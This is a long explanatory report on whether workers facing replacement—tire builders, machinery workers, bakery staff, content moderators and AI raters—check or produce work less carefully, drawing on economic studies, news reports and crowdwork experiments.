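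The trial varies the reward for sharing but not the threat of replacement, so it can't directly measure how much knowledge employees withhold because of the threat. Cullen and Perez-Truglia expect only 10–20% of employees (500 to 1,000 people) to respond to the invitation, and those who most fear replacement may ignore it. Employees who sign up can also leave out the most valuable things they know. The researchers plan to look at the time employees spend training their agents and the data they supply, which might reveal some of this withholding.

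### Recording the work instead of asking

An employer that doubts that its staff will explain their work can record them doing it. Meta tried this with the Model Capability Initiative, keystroke-tracking software that its employees resented. According to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, the software ran on the work computers of employees and contingent workers in the United States and also took occasional screenshots. Meta said its agents needed real examples of how people use computers.

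Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Through the program, Meta was therefore asking its staff to help train the agents whose work they would later check.

Many of them objected. RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster, reported that several employees called the software "dystopian" and that staff in the United States could not opt out. In early June, after more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

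Meta stopped the program later that month, but the immediate reason was a security failure. Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, reported that sensitive data had been left exposed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that an engineer had found that people across the company could see what the software collected, including private conversations. The program was still suspended two months later. Meta said participation would be optional if the program returned, but has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

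The petition is weak evidence that the threat of replacement makes people withhold knowledge. Some employees feared that the data would help Meta replace them, but others worried about exposing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The employees also objected openly, whereas a reviewer who withholds knowledge usually says nothing.

Recording would not capture everything a reviewer knows. It can show that an engineer opened an error log, spent four minutes on it and rejected the AI's code, but not what the engineer noticed, unless they typed it somewhere. Reviewers who object to the recording could also discuss difficult cases in person or on their own phones. In the 2025 survey by Cullen and colleagues, 59% of workers already had work-related information in personal messages. If reviewers moved more of the reasoning behind their verdicts into private conversations and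 messages, neither the AI nor the next reviewer could learn from it.

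## What happened to quality when workers knew they would be replaced

Careless checking and withheld knowledge leave few traces in an office, but a badly built tire eventually fails, and a code on its side shows which plant built it and in which week. Economists have used such records to study quality at factories that brought in replacement workers or threatened to. Others have studied factories and shops whose staff knew their workplace would soon close. None of these cases involved AI, but many of the workers stood to lose their livelihoods, unlike the volunteers in laboratory layoff experiments.

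### Tires built during a strike

In August 2000 Ford and the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires of a kind common on Ford Explorers. In most failures, the rubber tread suddenly came off the steel belts underneath. American regulators linked the Firestone tires they were investigating to 271 deaths. Tires from one plant, in Decatur, Illinois, had a much higher rate of claims than the rest.

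In early 1994 the company asked its Decatur workers to accept 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and 30% lower pay for new hires. The contract expired in April and the workers went on strike in July. The company began hiring replacements almost immediately, and in January 1995 it made them permanent. When the union offered in May 1995 to end the strike without conditions, the company replied that it would keep the replacements and take strikers back only as it needed them. The two sides did not settle until December 1996.

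Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared Decatur with the two other plants that made most of the tires of the same size. The Wilson, North Carolina, plant had no union and no strike. The Joliette, Quebec, plant had a six-month strike, but Quebec law bans replacement workers. For each plant and year, they used the codes to count the tires that had led to damage or injury claims, and compared this count with the number of tires the plant had produced.

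Four years after production, a Decatur tire from 1994–96 was at least 15 times as likely to have led to a claim as a tire from the other two plants. Part of that gap has other causes, but after controlling for output, the age and type of the tires, and general differences between plants and periods, Krueger and Mas still found 4.4 times as many claims for the tires that Decatur built during the dispute. Complaints to regulators, a separate set of records, followed a similar pattern, as did complaints about other sizes of tire from Decatur. Krueger and Mas estimate that the extra defects caused about 46 deaths.

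Firestone blamed the design of the Explorer and the low tire pressure that Ford recommended, but its own laboratory tests count against both explanations. Engineers took tires off the production line and ran them at increasing speeds until they burst, keeping load, pressure and temperature constant. Tires made at Decatur during the dispute lasted about 17 miles less than a comparison with other plants and later years would predict. They all still met the industry standard for their speed ratings, so an inspector who recorded only passes and failures would have seen no decline.

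### Why inexperience is not the whole explanation

The replacement workers' inexperience doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the bad tires. They were new to the job, and one retired Decatur worker told a reporter, "It takes two years to become a good tire builder." But if inexperience were the main cause, the worst tires should date from the first months of the strike. Krueger and Mas estimated how many complaints each month's tires produced relative to output, and the worst tires were not from those months.

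| When Decatur built the tires | Who was working | Complaints relative to output |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 1994 | Regular workers, facing demands for concessions and then working without a contract | High |
| Second half of 1994 to early 1995 | Mostly replacements and managers, with some union members who had crossed the picket line | Fairly low |
| Late 1995 to mid-1996 | Replacements alongside returning strikers | Highest |
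| After the settlement of December 1996 | A workforce with a contract | Similar to other plants |

Krueger and Mas conclude from this timing that the main problem was probably friction between replacements and returning strikers, or the accumulated effect of the conflict. The former president of the local union disputes the third row and says most strikers did not return until the settlement. Union press releases from the time suggest otherwise, as does a company executive's testimony that former strikers made up more than half of the Decatur workforce by 1996.

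Fatigue is a weaker explanation. The 12-hour shifts began during the strike, after the first peak in complaints, and remained after the settlement, when quality had recovered. But they stopped rotating between day and night, so fatigue may have made the second peak worse.

A better rival explanation is that the plant checked its tires less carefully. Krueger and Mas acknowledge that managers may have become less vigilant about finding and scrapping bad tires in the second half of 1995. Workers later described heavy pressure to meet production numbers, and according to one news report, quotas made thorough inspection nearly impossible. If so, the second peak could have happened without anybody building worse tires. It would still be evidence that poor checking is dangerous, but the cause would be time pressure from managers, not inspectors losing motivation.

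The tire codes identify the week a tire was made but not who made it, so nobody knows whether the bad tires of 1996 came mainly from returning strikers, mainly from replacements or from both. The union also said that supervisors gave returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines, which could have caused defects even if the strikers were trying as hard as ever.

Decatur is also an extreme case. Economists studied it because its tires had killed people, and a strike that left quality unchanged would probably have attracted no attention. Krueger and Mas warn against extending the result to other settings.

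### Bulldozers and a threat to replace the strikers

Alexandre Mas then looked for the same effect at Caterpillar, which makes construction machinery at many plants and had no comparable recall. Its contract with the United Auto Workers expired in September 1991, and no new one took effect until 1998. During a strike in April 1992, Caterpillar wrote to the strikers that they could lose their jobs, possibly to permanent replacements, if they did not return within five days. The union called off the strike within two weeks without a contract. Its leaders then told members to "work to rule", following orders exactly and showing no initiative. A second strike, from June 1994 to December 1995, involved 13,000 workers, and Caterpillar kept its plants running with office staff, new hires and temporary workers.

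*Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production* (Mas, 2007) uses records of more than 48,000 used machines sold at auction between 1994 and 2002. Serial numbers show whether a machine was made in the United States, where most plants were in the dispute, or abroad. Mas could therefore compare American and foreign machines of the same model and production year that were auctioned in the same year.

American machines built in 1990 sold for almost 4% more than their foreign equivalents, while those built in 1991 sold for 2% less. Their relative prices did not fully recover until the dispute was nearly over. On average, the dispute reduced the price of an American machine by about 5%, or $4,000 on a typical price of $80,000. Owners also resold these machines at auction about 30% more often than comparable equipment.

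Appraisers at the auctions rated the machines from the dispute slightly worse, but that difference would explain a price gap of well under 1%. Buyers seem to have known about faults that the appraisers could not see. That fits with workers taking less care over hidden parts of the machines. A bolt tightened to the wrong torque, for example, may go unnoticed until the machine has been used for years.

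Buyers could also have been reacting to rumors. The union publicized customers' complaints during the dispute, and in 1993 *The Economist* reported that Caterpillar's customers and dealers were talking about falling quality. A bad reputation would lower prices even if the machines were sound. The appraisals count against this explanation, though not decisively, since appraisers may have heard the same rumors.

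The 5% discount also depends on comparing similar machines. A simpler analysis of the whole sample, which did not match them, found no discount. Mas attributes this to a fall in American production during the dispute, which made the machines scarcer and raised their price. That is plausible, but it means the 5% comes only from models that Caterpillar built both in the United States and abroad, which account for 40% of the sample.

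As at Decatur, inexperienced replacements can't be the only cause. The discount applies to machines from nearly the whole dispute, including those the regular workforce built in the years between the strikes.

The threat of replacement can't be the only cause either. Caterpillar's prices fell for machines built in 1991, before the company threatened to replace anyone. Decatur's first peak in complaints also came before the strike and the first replacements. In both cases, experienced workers seem to have become less careful when their employer demanded concessions, and the threat of replacement later added to that dispute. These studies are therefore better evidence about resentment than about replacement. A reviewer who expects to lose the job but thinks the employer has behaved fairly may react quite differently.

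Mas suggests that the union held out for so long partly because it hoped that worse machines would cost Caterpillar enough to make it give in. Most reviewers can't use poor quality as leverage in this way, because a rater who works alone for a contractor has nobody to bargain with.

Caterpillar probably gained overall. Mas estimates that lower quality reduced the machines' value to their users by at least $400 million, while the labor savings, if they lasted, were worth about $1.4 billion to the company. The first figure leaves out customers who switched to other brands. An employer that saves enough by automating might likewise accept worse checking, especially if other people bear most of the harm.

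### Factories that did better before closing

Studies have found that productivity can rise in factories threatened with closure. *Workers' Last Performance* (Bergman and Wigblad, 1999) examined four industrial workplaces where the threat was open or hidden. Productivity rose in all four, which surprised the researchers. They reject the idea that managers had frightened people into working harder, and describe improvements that began locally.

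Magnus Hansson, a business economist at Örebro University in Sweden, later studied closures at ten manufacturing companies. He used the factories' own production statistics, along with interviews and observation at three of the companies, according to a press release from the science news service idw. His explanation in the release is that managers become busy with the closure and leave daily operations to the workers, who take on more responsibility and become more efficient. In several cases, people with no formal authority became informal leaders.

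If these gains are real, they are hard to explain with the simple model of checking effort, in which people who are certain to lose their jobs have no selfish reason to try. Workers may have tried out of pride, or to show the owners that closing the factory was a mistake. Some may also have hoped that a good final year would change the owners' minds.

But productivity can rise while quality falls. Suppose a closing factory has 100 workers, of whom 90 make goods and ten inspect them. If the inspectors join the production line and work as fast as everyone else, output rises by 11%. Nobody stops the faulty goods, which count as output in the production statistics. Decatur's bad tires also counted as output when they left the plant, and claims were most frequent when tires were about five years old. Customers of a closing factory may not discover such faults until after it has shut, when they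 can no longer complain to it.

A closing factory can also save time by not training new staff, maintaining machines for the long term or preparing new products. These savings would raise output per worker even if everybody worked as before. The closure studies are therefore good evidence that people keep working when they know their factory will close, but weak evidence that they remain careful. To test that, researchers would need to compare the number of faults inspectors caught with the number customers later found, before and after the announcement.

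### Shops with four weeks left

Evidence from a German bakery chain also makes the closure effect look less general. Friebel, Heinz and Zubanov (2016), in *The Effect of Announced Downsizing on Workplace Performance*, studied a company with 193 shops that decided to give up 57 of the weakest, selling 43 to other firms and closing 14. Staff learned their own shop's fate only four weeks in advance, and the timing varied from shop to shop, so the researchers could separate the effect of the news from seasonal changes and the shops' earlier weakness.

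In the month of the announcement, sales fell by 21% in shops that were to close and by 6% in shops that were to change owners. A later version of the study, *Downsizing Announcements, Job Security Perceptions, and Worksite Performance* (Friebel, Heinz and colleagues, 2021), reports falls of 26% and 7%. The shops kept the same opening hours, staff schedules, products and prices.

The researchers think the staff put in less effort. In the shops that were to change owners, most of the decline came from fewer customer visits rather than smaller purchases, which would fit with slower service making the queues longer. District managers also complained that more workers failed to turn up. But customers may also have reacted to the news. Regulars who learned that their bakery was closing might have switched to another, which could explain part of the much larger fall in the closing shops.

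This study does not measure quality either. The company had been sending mystery shoppers, who pose as customers and score the service, but the scores end in May 2014, just before the first announcements. A 21% fall in sales could mean that staff served fewer people but with the usual care, or that they served everyone badly.

Hansson argues that workers in a closing factory do better than those in a shrinking one because they know what will happen, while layoffs create uncertainty and conflict. But certainty can't be enough, because sales fell sharply in the closing bakery shops even though staff had a definite date and most had been offered another job in the company.

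Two other conditions, length of notice and autonomy, may matter more. Four weeks gives people little time to get over the news and reorganize their work, whereas *Goal setting and plant closure* (Häsänen, Hellgren and Hansson, 2011) describes a closure that lasted 29 months. Hansson's factory workers took over decisions from distracted managers, while the bakery staff kept the same routines and gained no new control. But managers in the 29-month closure kept setting high productivity goals throughout, so workers in a closing factory are not always left to themselves. No study has varied notice and autonomy separately, and factories differ from shops in many other ways.

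Severance pay seems to have mixed effects. *Understanding the determinants of well-being and organizational attitudes during a plant closure* surveyed 129 workers at a Swedish plant that was shutting down. Workers who were satisfied with their severance package were less inclined to leave early, but also felt fewer obligations to the company. Those who thought the company had communicated fairly had more positive attitudes. A reviewer satisfied with their severance might therefore stay until the end but feel less obliged to read every item properly. This is only a possibility, because the survey measured attitudes and not work.

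In the bakery study, sales fell further in shops where more of the staff had permanent contracts, although permanent staff were at less risk of unemployment than temporary staff. In the 2021 version, declines were likewise larger where employees had felt more secure beforehand. Fear of unemployment would have produced the opposite pattern, so the staff were probably reacting to a broken promise. Raters on short contracts, like the Dutch agency workers, may therefore react less than a company's own staff.

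Raters and moderators may otherwise be more like the bakery staff than Hansson's factory workers, because their guidelines prescribe how to do the work and a vendor can end a project at short notice. Safety engineers who get a year's warning and are free to run their own checks would be more like the factory workers.

### Separating the people who leave from the people who arrive

When quality falls during a replacement, the departing workers may have stopped caring, or the new ones may not know the job yet. At Decatur and Caterpillar, the two groups overlapped or took turns, so the timing of the defects gives some indication of which group was responsible.

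Offshoring usually mixes the two effects more thoroughly. Suppose a company tells its software support staff to train their replacements abroad, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt then drops from 80% to 65%. The new team may lack experience, or the old team may have left things out of the training. The new team may also have less time per customer, because the company moved the work to save money. A before-and-after comparison would combine all these causes, so it would be a mistake to blame the old team for the whole drop.

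The company could isolate the old team's effect by having some new staff learn from people about to lose their jobs and others from people moving to different posts. If both groups of teachers know the work equally well, a difference between their pupils would show how the threat of job loss affects teaching. The company could also track the problems the old team solves between the announcement and the handover, when no successor is involved yet. The bakery study does something similar, since the same people ran the shops before and after the news.

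The same confusion arises when a company replaces human reviewers with AI in stages. If more harmful posts get through during the handover, the automated system may be worse at catching them than the moderators were, the moderators may be checking less carefully, or both. The company can tell which only if it records whether a person or the system made each decision.

### From making things to checking them

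Nearly all the threatened workers in these cases made or sold something. A resentful tire builder can put new defects into a tire, while a reviewer who stops paying attention mostly lets through defects that the AI has already made. The AI's error rate therefore limits the damage, unless the reviewer starts spoiling sound outputs. If 1% of outputs are faulty and a careful reviewer catches 80% of the faults, two in every 1,000 outputs are faulty after review. If the reviewer approves everything unread, ten are, a fivefold increase similar in proportion to the one at Decatur.

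Careless checking is also harder to notice. A tire builder who skips a step may leave a visible gap or hold up the next worker, and the fall in bakery sales was obvious within a month. But a reviewer who stops reading may only seem to be working faster.

The returning strikers at Decatur were probably closest to the position of someone who reviews an AI, because they worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. Building a tire could take 29 steps, so some strikers presumably handled parts that a replacement had prepared. A striker who noticed a badly prepared part could fix it, report it or use it anyway. Krueger and Mas suggest that friction among production workers, supervisors and inspectors may have contributed to the defects, but they have no records of who noticed which problems.

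More bad tires left the plant, even though strikers who wanted to prove that the replacements were incompetent had a good reason to point out bad work. A threatened reviewer has a similar reason to report the AI's faults. The strikers may have been too angry to help the company, or afraid of supervisors who, according to the union, fired people for small infractions. They may also have reported faults to managers who wanted the tires shipped.

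## Content moderators and AI raters whose work is being automated

Unlike the tire builders and bakery staff, content moderators and AI raters risk being replaced by systems that learned from their own decisions. Unions and journalists have followed the cuts closely, so it is fairly clear who lost their jobs and when, but much less clear whether reviewers did worse work as a result. Most of the evidence on that comes from workers' own accounts and a few leaked documents, while the controlled experiments used online workers whose jobs were not under threat.

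### TikTok's moderation cuts

Since 2024, TikTok has repeatedly cut the trust and safety teams that enforce its rules. In October 2024 it announced 500 layoffs, mostly of moderators, and presented them as an attempt to improve the quality of moderation, according to Nusca's *TikTok layoffs favor AI moderation* (2024). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) put the job losses in Malaysia at about 500 and reported that the company had warned at least 125 people in the UK that their jobs were at risk. A company email gave accuracy and consistency as reasons.

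In the summer of 2025, TikTok's Berlin moderators learned from a management message that the company planned to close their department of about 150 people. *TikTok Germany moderators raise alarm over layoff plans*, an AFP report published by eNCA, describes a protest of about 50 people with a banner reading "we trained your machines, pay us what we deserve". On July 23 the staff held a one-day strike, the first by employees of a social network in Germany according to heise online's *Berlin*. Their union, ver.di, wanted longer notice periods and severance pay of three years' salary. It pointed out that many moderators were not German citizens and would lose their right to live in the country along with their jobs.

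The staff went on strike again in September, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that keeps a database of large job cuts, but they did not save the department. *TikTok Berlin Moderation Layoffs Finalized as Social Plan Is Set*, a machine-written news summary from Particle.news, reports that TikTok dismissed about 150 people and that ver.di ended the dispute without the collective agreement it wanted. An arbitration committee set minimum severance at €17,000, with more for staff who had long service, children or a disability, and a bonus for anyone who agreed not to sue.

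TikTok announced cuts in London in August 2025 and later dismissed about 400 moderators there. Three of them have taken the company to an employment tribunal because the cuts came while their union was preparing a ballot. TechRepublic's *Sacked TikTok UK Staff Launch Legal Action Over Union Vote Timing* reports that TikTok calls the claim "baseless."

On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced that it intended to cut 667 jobs in Dublin, or 40% of its Irish staff, mainly in the department that sets and applies moderation policy for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) quotes a union letter saying that the people at risk included the specialists who write the rules and those who deal with child abuse material and violent extremism. The company later planned 320 new posts, which reduced the net loss to about 300, according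 to *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026). *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that within weeks it was planning another round of layoffs. TikTok staff in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia also lost their jobs that summer, according to *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026).

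AI is only part of the reason for these job losses. The union ver.di said in its strike statement, *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), that the Berlin work would go partly to outside companies with much worse working conditions. In London, some of the moderators were to be replaced by agency workers in other countries, according to a Sky News report carried by Channel 103, a Jersey radio station. Because TikTok's moderators faced offshoring as well as the threat of being replaced by AI, even perfect data on their checking would not show how much of any decline came from the AI threat.

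### What TikTok and its moderators say about quality

During the London dispute, TikTok said that it now removed 91% of rule-breaking content automatically and that AI tools had reduced moderators' exposure to graphic content by 76% in a year, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’*. The company also wanted to concentrate the remaining work at fewer sites.

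The reduction in graphic content could improve moderators' checking as well as their health. The Berlin team had to watch suicides, terrorist propaganda and sexual violence against children. Moderators reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, according to The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025). That is one every 29 seconds in an eight-hour shift. People who see less of this material are presumably less exhausted and can pay more attention to what remains.

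The moderators argue that AI doesn't understand context. They said that TikTok's system repeatedly marked posts with rainbow flags as controversial or as hate speech, and that it flagged harmless posts about Berlin's Pride event for breaking the rules on political protest. Correcting such false alarms is part of a moderator's job. But a few examples can't establish an error rate. Moderators trying to save their jobs have good reason to choose the most embarrassing examples, and TikTok had just as much reason to emphasize its 91% figure.

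British members of parliament asked TikTok for better evidence about the safety of using more AI in moderation. The House of Commons science and technology committee said the greater use of AI contradicted the company's earlier statements about the importance of human moderators, according to The Independent. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said in November 2025 that TikTok had "come up empty to show" that the change would not put users at greater risk.

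### Why removal and appeal figures can mislead

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. People were therefore responsible for at most about 5.6 million of the removals.

The automated share would also rise if moderators got worse. If they found only half as many violations, they would remove 2.8 million videos instead of 5.6 million, and the automated share would go up from 97% to 98.5%. The AI would be no better than before, and another 2.8 million harmful videos would stay up. So the increase from 91% to 97% may reflect better AI, but having fewer moderators, or less careful ones, would push the figure in the same direction. (The two percentages may not count quite the same thing, either.)

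Appeals are also a poor measure of how carefully moderators check. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderation decisions they reverse after complaints, but most successful complaints presumably come from people whose posts the platform wrongly removed, so reversals mainly count false alarms. The Act also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated tools are, but these don't isolate the moderators' own care.

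A moderator who stops checking can have fewer removals reversed on appeal. If 200 of 1,000 flagged videos break the rules, a careful moderator might remove 180 of them and wrongly remove 40 others. If half of those 40 uploaders appeal and win, 20 removals are reversed. A moderator who reviews only a third of the videos properly and approves the rest unread will remove about 60 of the 200 and wrongly remove about 13 others, which leads to about 7 reversals at the same rate of successful appeals. Reversals fall by about two-thirds, but missed violations rise from 20 to about 140.

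TikTok could have measured how the threat of dismissal affected the work of its Berlin team, which moderated content for the German-speaking region. Months of strikes and legal proceedings passed between the announcement and the dismissals. The company could have rechecked a random sample of the team's decisions from before and after the announcement, and done the same for a team working in another language whose jobs were safe. If only the Berlin team had started to miss more violations, the announcement would be the likely cause. Strikes and updates to the AI would have complicated the comparison, though, and by 2025 it may have been hard to find a TikTok moderation team that felt safe.

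The strikes aren't evidence of careless work. Moderators who wanted to pressure TikTok could do so openly, and many seem to care about the people who use the platform. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators "protect the public" from what the algorithm misses. Someone who thinks this way is unlikely to approve a child abuse video because the company is about to dismiss them. Moderators probably feel less bound by conscience in duller cases, such as spam or a slightly misleading advertisement, where a miss hardly seems to hurt anyone.

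### Google's raters

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters for Google's AI products. It managed around 1,800 of them in early 2025, according to a union complaint reported by Fortune (2025). They included "super raters," a team of writers, teachers and people with advanced degrees that Google began building in 2023. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors who worked on products such as Google's Gemini chatbot lost their jobs without warning, most of them at GlobalLogic. Some feared they had trained the systems that replaced them, according to Goreja's (2025) summary of a WIRED investigation.

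WIRED saw internal documents that support that fear. They indicated that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system to rate answers automatically, with the aim of replacing them. The documents are stronger evidence than a rater's suspicion because they show what the employer was planning, but they do not show that the automated rater was ready by August or that it caused the layoffs. GlobalLogic was also in a dispute with its raters over pay and working conditions.

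Google responded that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions. It has also told the Guardian that ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure how well its systems work, and that they do not directly affect its models. That statement and the documents could both be accurate. Even if Google does not use the ratings to change Gemini, a vendor could use them to build an automated rater that threatens the raters' jobs.

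Raters have complained more about time limits than about replacement. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces a Guardian report based partly on interviews with ten of Google's AI trainers. They said they had become disillusioned because of isolation, tighter deadlines and worries that the product wasn't safe. Six months after one of them joined, her time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words, and sometimes more.

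She thought the shorter limit harmed the quality of her work. That seems likely, since reading 500 words takes only a few minutes but checking the facts in them can take much longer. Nobody has published a comparison of ratings made under the two limits, but GlobalLogic could easily produce one by having some raters judge the same answers in 15 minutes and others in 30.

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60% of raters with time targets reported having skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping is more honest than guessing, but it means the longest and hardest answers are the least likely to get a rating. A worker at Telus, another vendor, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours, with no pay for any extra time.

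For some raters, the threat of losing their job makes time pressure worse. A contractor on Google projects called the time target "the almighty driver. Specifically in the context of all the layoffs," because nobody knew what else might keep them employed. This is a direct account of job insecurity making a rater favor the part of the work a manager can measure, but it comes from one person and concerns layoffs in general rather than replacement by AI.

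Others did not believe that good work would protect them. One rater with a PhD said that people were "randomly let go" however well they performed, and that some who had been promised raises were the first to lose their jobs. Unclear standards probably strengthen this belief, since only 14% of respondents said their employer had made it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing.

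Even so, some raters kept paying attention. One in Arkansas had recently noticed that a model recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, which the rater knew was wrong. Another said that she and her colleagues were working hard to save the companies from embarrassment. Both had agreed to talk to a union about their work, however, and raters who click through tasks without reading them have less reason to volunteer.

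The survey has other weaknesses. In the invitation to take part, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, TechEquity and AWU-CWA told people that the results would support organizations "working to build worker power," which may have encouraged respondents to report problems. Some percentages are also inconsistent or easy to misread. According to the report, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack training for, but 37% said this happened only "sometimes," which could mean once a month. The survey ended in July 2025, just before the GlobalLogic layoffs, so it couldn't measure their effect on the raters who remained.

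### Contractors who let AI do the rating

OpenAI uses outside contractors to read conversations with ChatGPT and to rate and criticize its answers. Some of its projects involve more than 10,000 people. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the technology site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that the contractors' employers have dismissed several of them for using AI to do this work.

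There is good evidence that some contractors use AI to do their work. Internal documents contain a ban on it and instructions for reviewers on how to spot it, and one contractor showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a vendor that employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. How common the practice is remains unknown. One contractor said that "tons" of people had been caught, but reviewers can count only the people they catch, and their instructions are not to use AI detection software because it is unreliable.

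The dismissed contractor said they used AI because they "needed a little boost" and because they felt no joy in the work and no sense that they were contributing to society. The first reason suggests tiredness or a wish to save effort, and the second suggests that the work seemed pointless. Reviewers look for people who finish very quickly, and finishing quickly would also fit with a wish to save time.

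Another contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, said they deliberately sabotaged the work. They either chose between answers at random, without paying attention, or purposely chose the worst one. They had felt guilty about the work, so the motive seems to have been an objection to AI or to their own part in building it.

Fear of replacement could explain either contractor's behavior, but a worker with a secure job can also find rating pointless or object to AI on principle. The cases show that raters sometimes withdraw effort or deliberately give bad ratings, but not that they do so because their jobs are threatened.

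The saboteur doubted that the bad ratings mattered when hundreds of other people were rating too. Whether they matter depends on how the company combines ratings. Suppose three contractors compare each pair of answers, the majority decides, and each contractor picks the better answer 80% of the time when they try. The majority is then right about 90% of the time. If one of the three chooses at random, the majority is right 80% of the time, so the company pays for three ratings that are no more accurate than one from a contractor who tries. If one of them tries to pick the worse answer, accuracy falls to about 70%. But if only one contractor in a hundred does this, few panels will include a saboteur, and average accuracy hardly changes.

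Sabotage of this kind is also fairly easy to detect. In the same example, two honest contractors agree on 68% of pairs. Someone who chooses at random agrees with an honest contractor on 50%, and someone who deliberately picks the worse answer agrees on only 32%. Both would stand out after a few hundred pairs.

Checking how often contractors agree with each other would not catch one who copies an AI's choices. If the AI is about as accurate as an honest rater, its choices will agree with other people's about as often. If several contractors use the same AI, they will agree with each other even more, and their shared mistakes would look like a consensus. Those mistakes would also tend to be the ones that matter most, because an AI that writes a false statement may well approve the same statement when rating it. Contractors have more reason to cheat this way as AI improves, since the copied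 answers are more often right.

Employers sometimes encourage the same practice. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, a super rater at GlobalLogic, said he was told to ask Gemini about anything he didn't know instead of researching it himself, so that he could finish in five minutes. A rater who follows that instruction isn't cheating or withdrawing effort, but Google still gets an evaluation of Gemini that relies partly on Gemini's own answers.

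### What experiments on online workers measured

Experiments can show how pay, purpose and supervision affect annotation, because researchers control all three and can score the results. None of the experiments described here tested the threat of replacement, but they did test several other explanations for poor-quality ratings.

Higher pay does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor market, different amounts for tasks such as putting traffic-camera pictures in order. Those paid more completed more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate may not have felt generous. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work did improve quality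 in some tasks, but only where trying harder led to better answers.

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning in Crowdsourcing Markets*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) tested whether a sense of purpose affects how much and how well people work. They hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to label medical images. One group was told that they were marking tumor cells to help medical researchers, a second was told nothing about the purpose, and a third was told that the researchers would discard the labels. People who knew they were helping research labeled more images than those told nothing, with no significant difference in quality. Those who thought their labels would be discarded labeled as many images as those told nothing, but less accurately.

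The result for the discarded labels makes the dismissed OpenAI contractor's explanation more believable, since people seem to take less care when they see no point in the work. Raters who are training their replacements are in a different situation, because they know that somebody will use their labels. They may care about the result even if they dislike its effect on their jobs.

According to *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of online workers secretly used AI when they had to summarize a text, and found that restricting copying and pasting could halve this share. Summarizing is an obvious job for a chatbot, so the share may be quite different among workers who choose between two answers.

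Almog and colleagues tested whether people work differently when an AI will judge the result. They asked 208 Americans on the survey platform Prolific to write interesting, effortful and accurate captions for 20 pictures of daily life. About half knew that a graduate student would grade their captions, and the rest knew that ChatGPT would. Everyone received $8, plus $1 for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. Both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption.

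| | Writers who expected a human judge | Writers who expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 229 | 251 |
| Average time per caption (seconds) | 94 | 85 |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Average grade from graduate students (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time and were about twice as likely to paste text from elsewhere. Almog and colleagues conclude that they produced more work of lower quality. ChatGPT gave their captions lower grades than other participants' captions, but graduate students gave them slightly higher grades. The students' grades support the conclusion only after adjustment for length.

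Adjusting for length matters because the graduate students rated longer captions higher, by about one point for every 100 characters. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so they should have scored about 0.22 points higher, but they scored only 0.10 higher. At equal length, they would have scored roughly 0.12 points lower. The people who wrote them seem to have taken less care over each line, but their employer still got captions that the graduate students rated slightly higher overall.

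The lower quality may be partly due to how people felt about their judge. When asked how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money, people with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5 and people with ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Pasting does not explain the lower quality, because the graduate students graded pasted captions higher than the other captions. Leniency is also an unlikely explanation, because the bonus always went to the top 30% for each judge, so nobody could earn more by having a lenient one.

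The experiment also shows why it is hard to find out how many raters use AI by asking them. Only 13 of the 208 participants admitted to using a tool like ChatGPT. When the researchers offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would classify any of their captions as AI-written, 29 predicted that it would. Yet 26 participants had pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, and only half of those 26 had predicted that the software would flag them.

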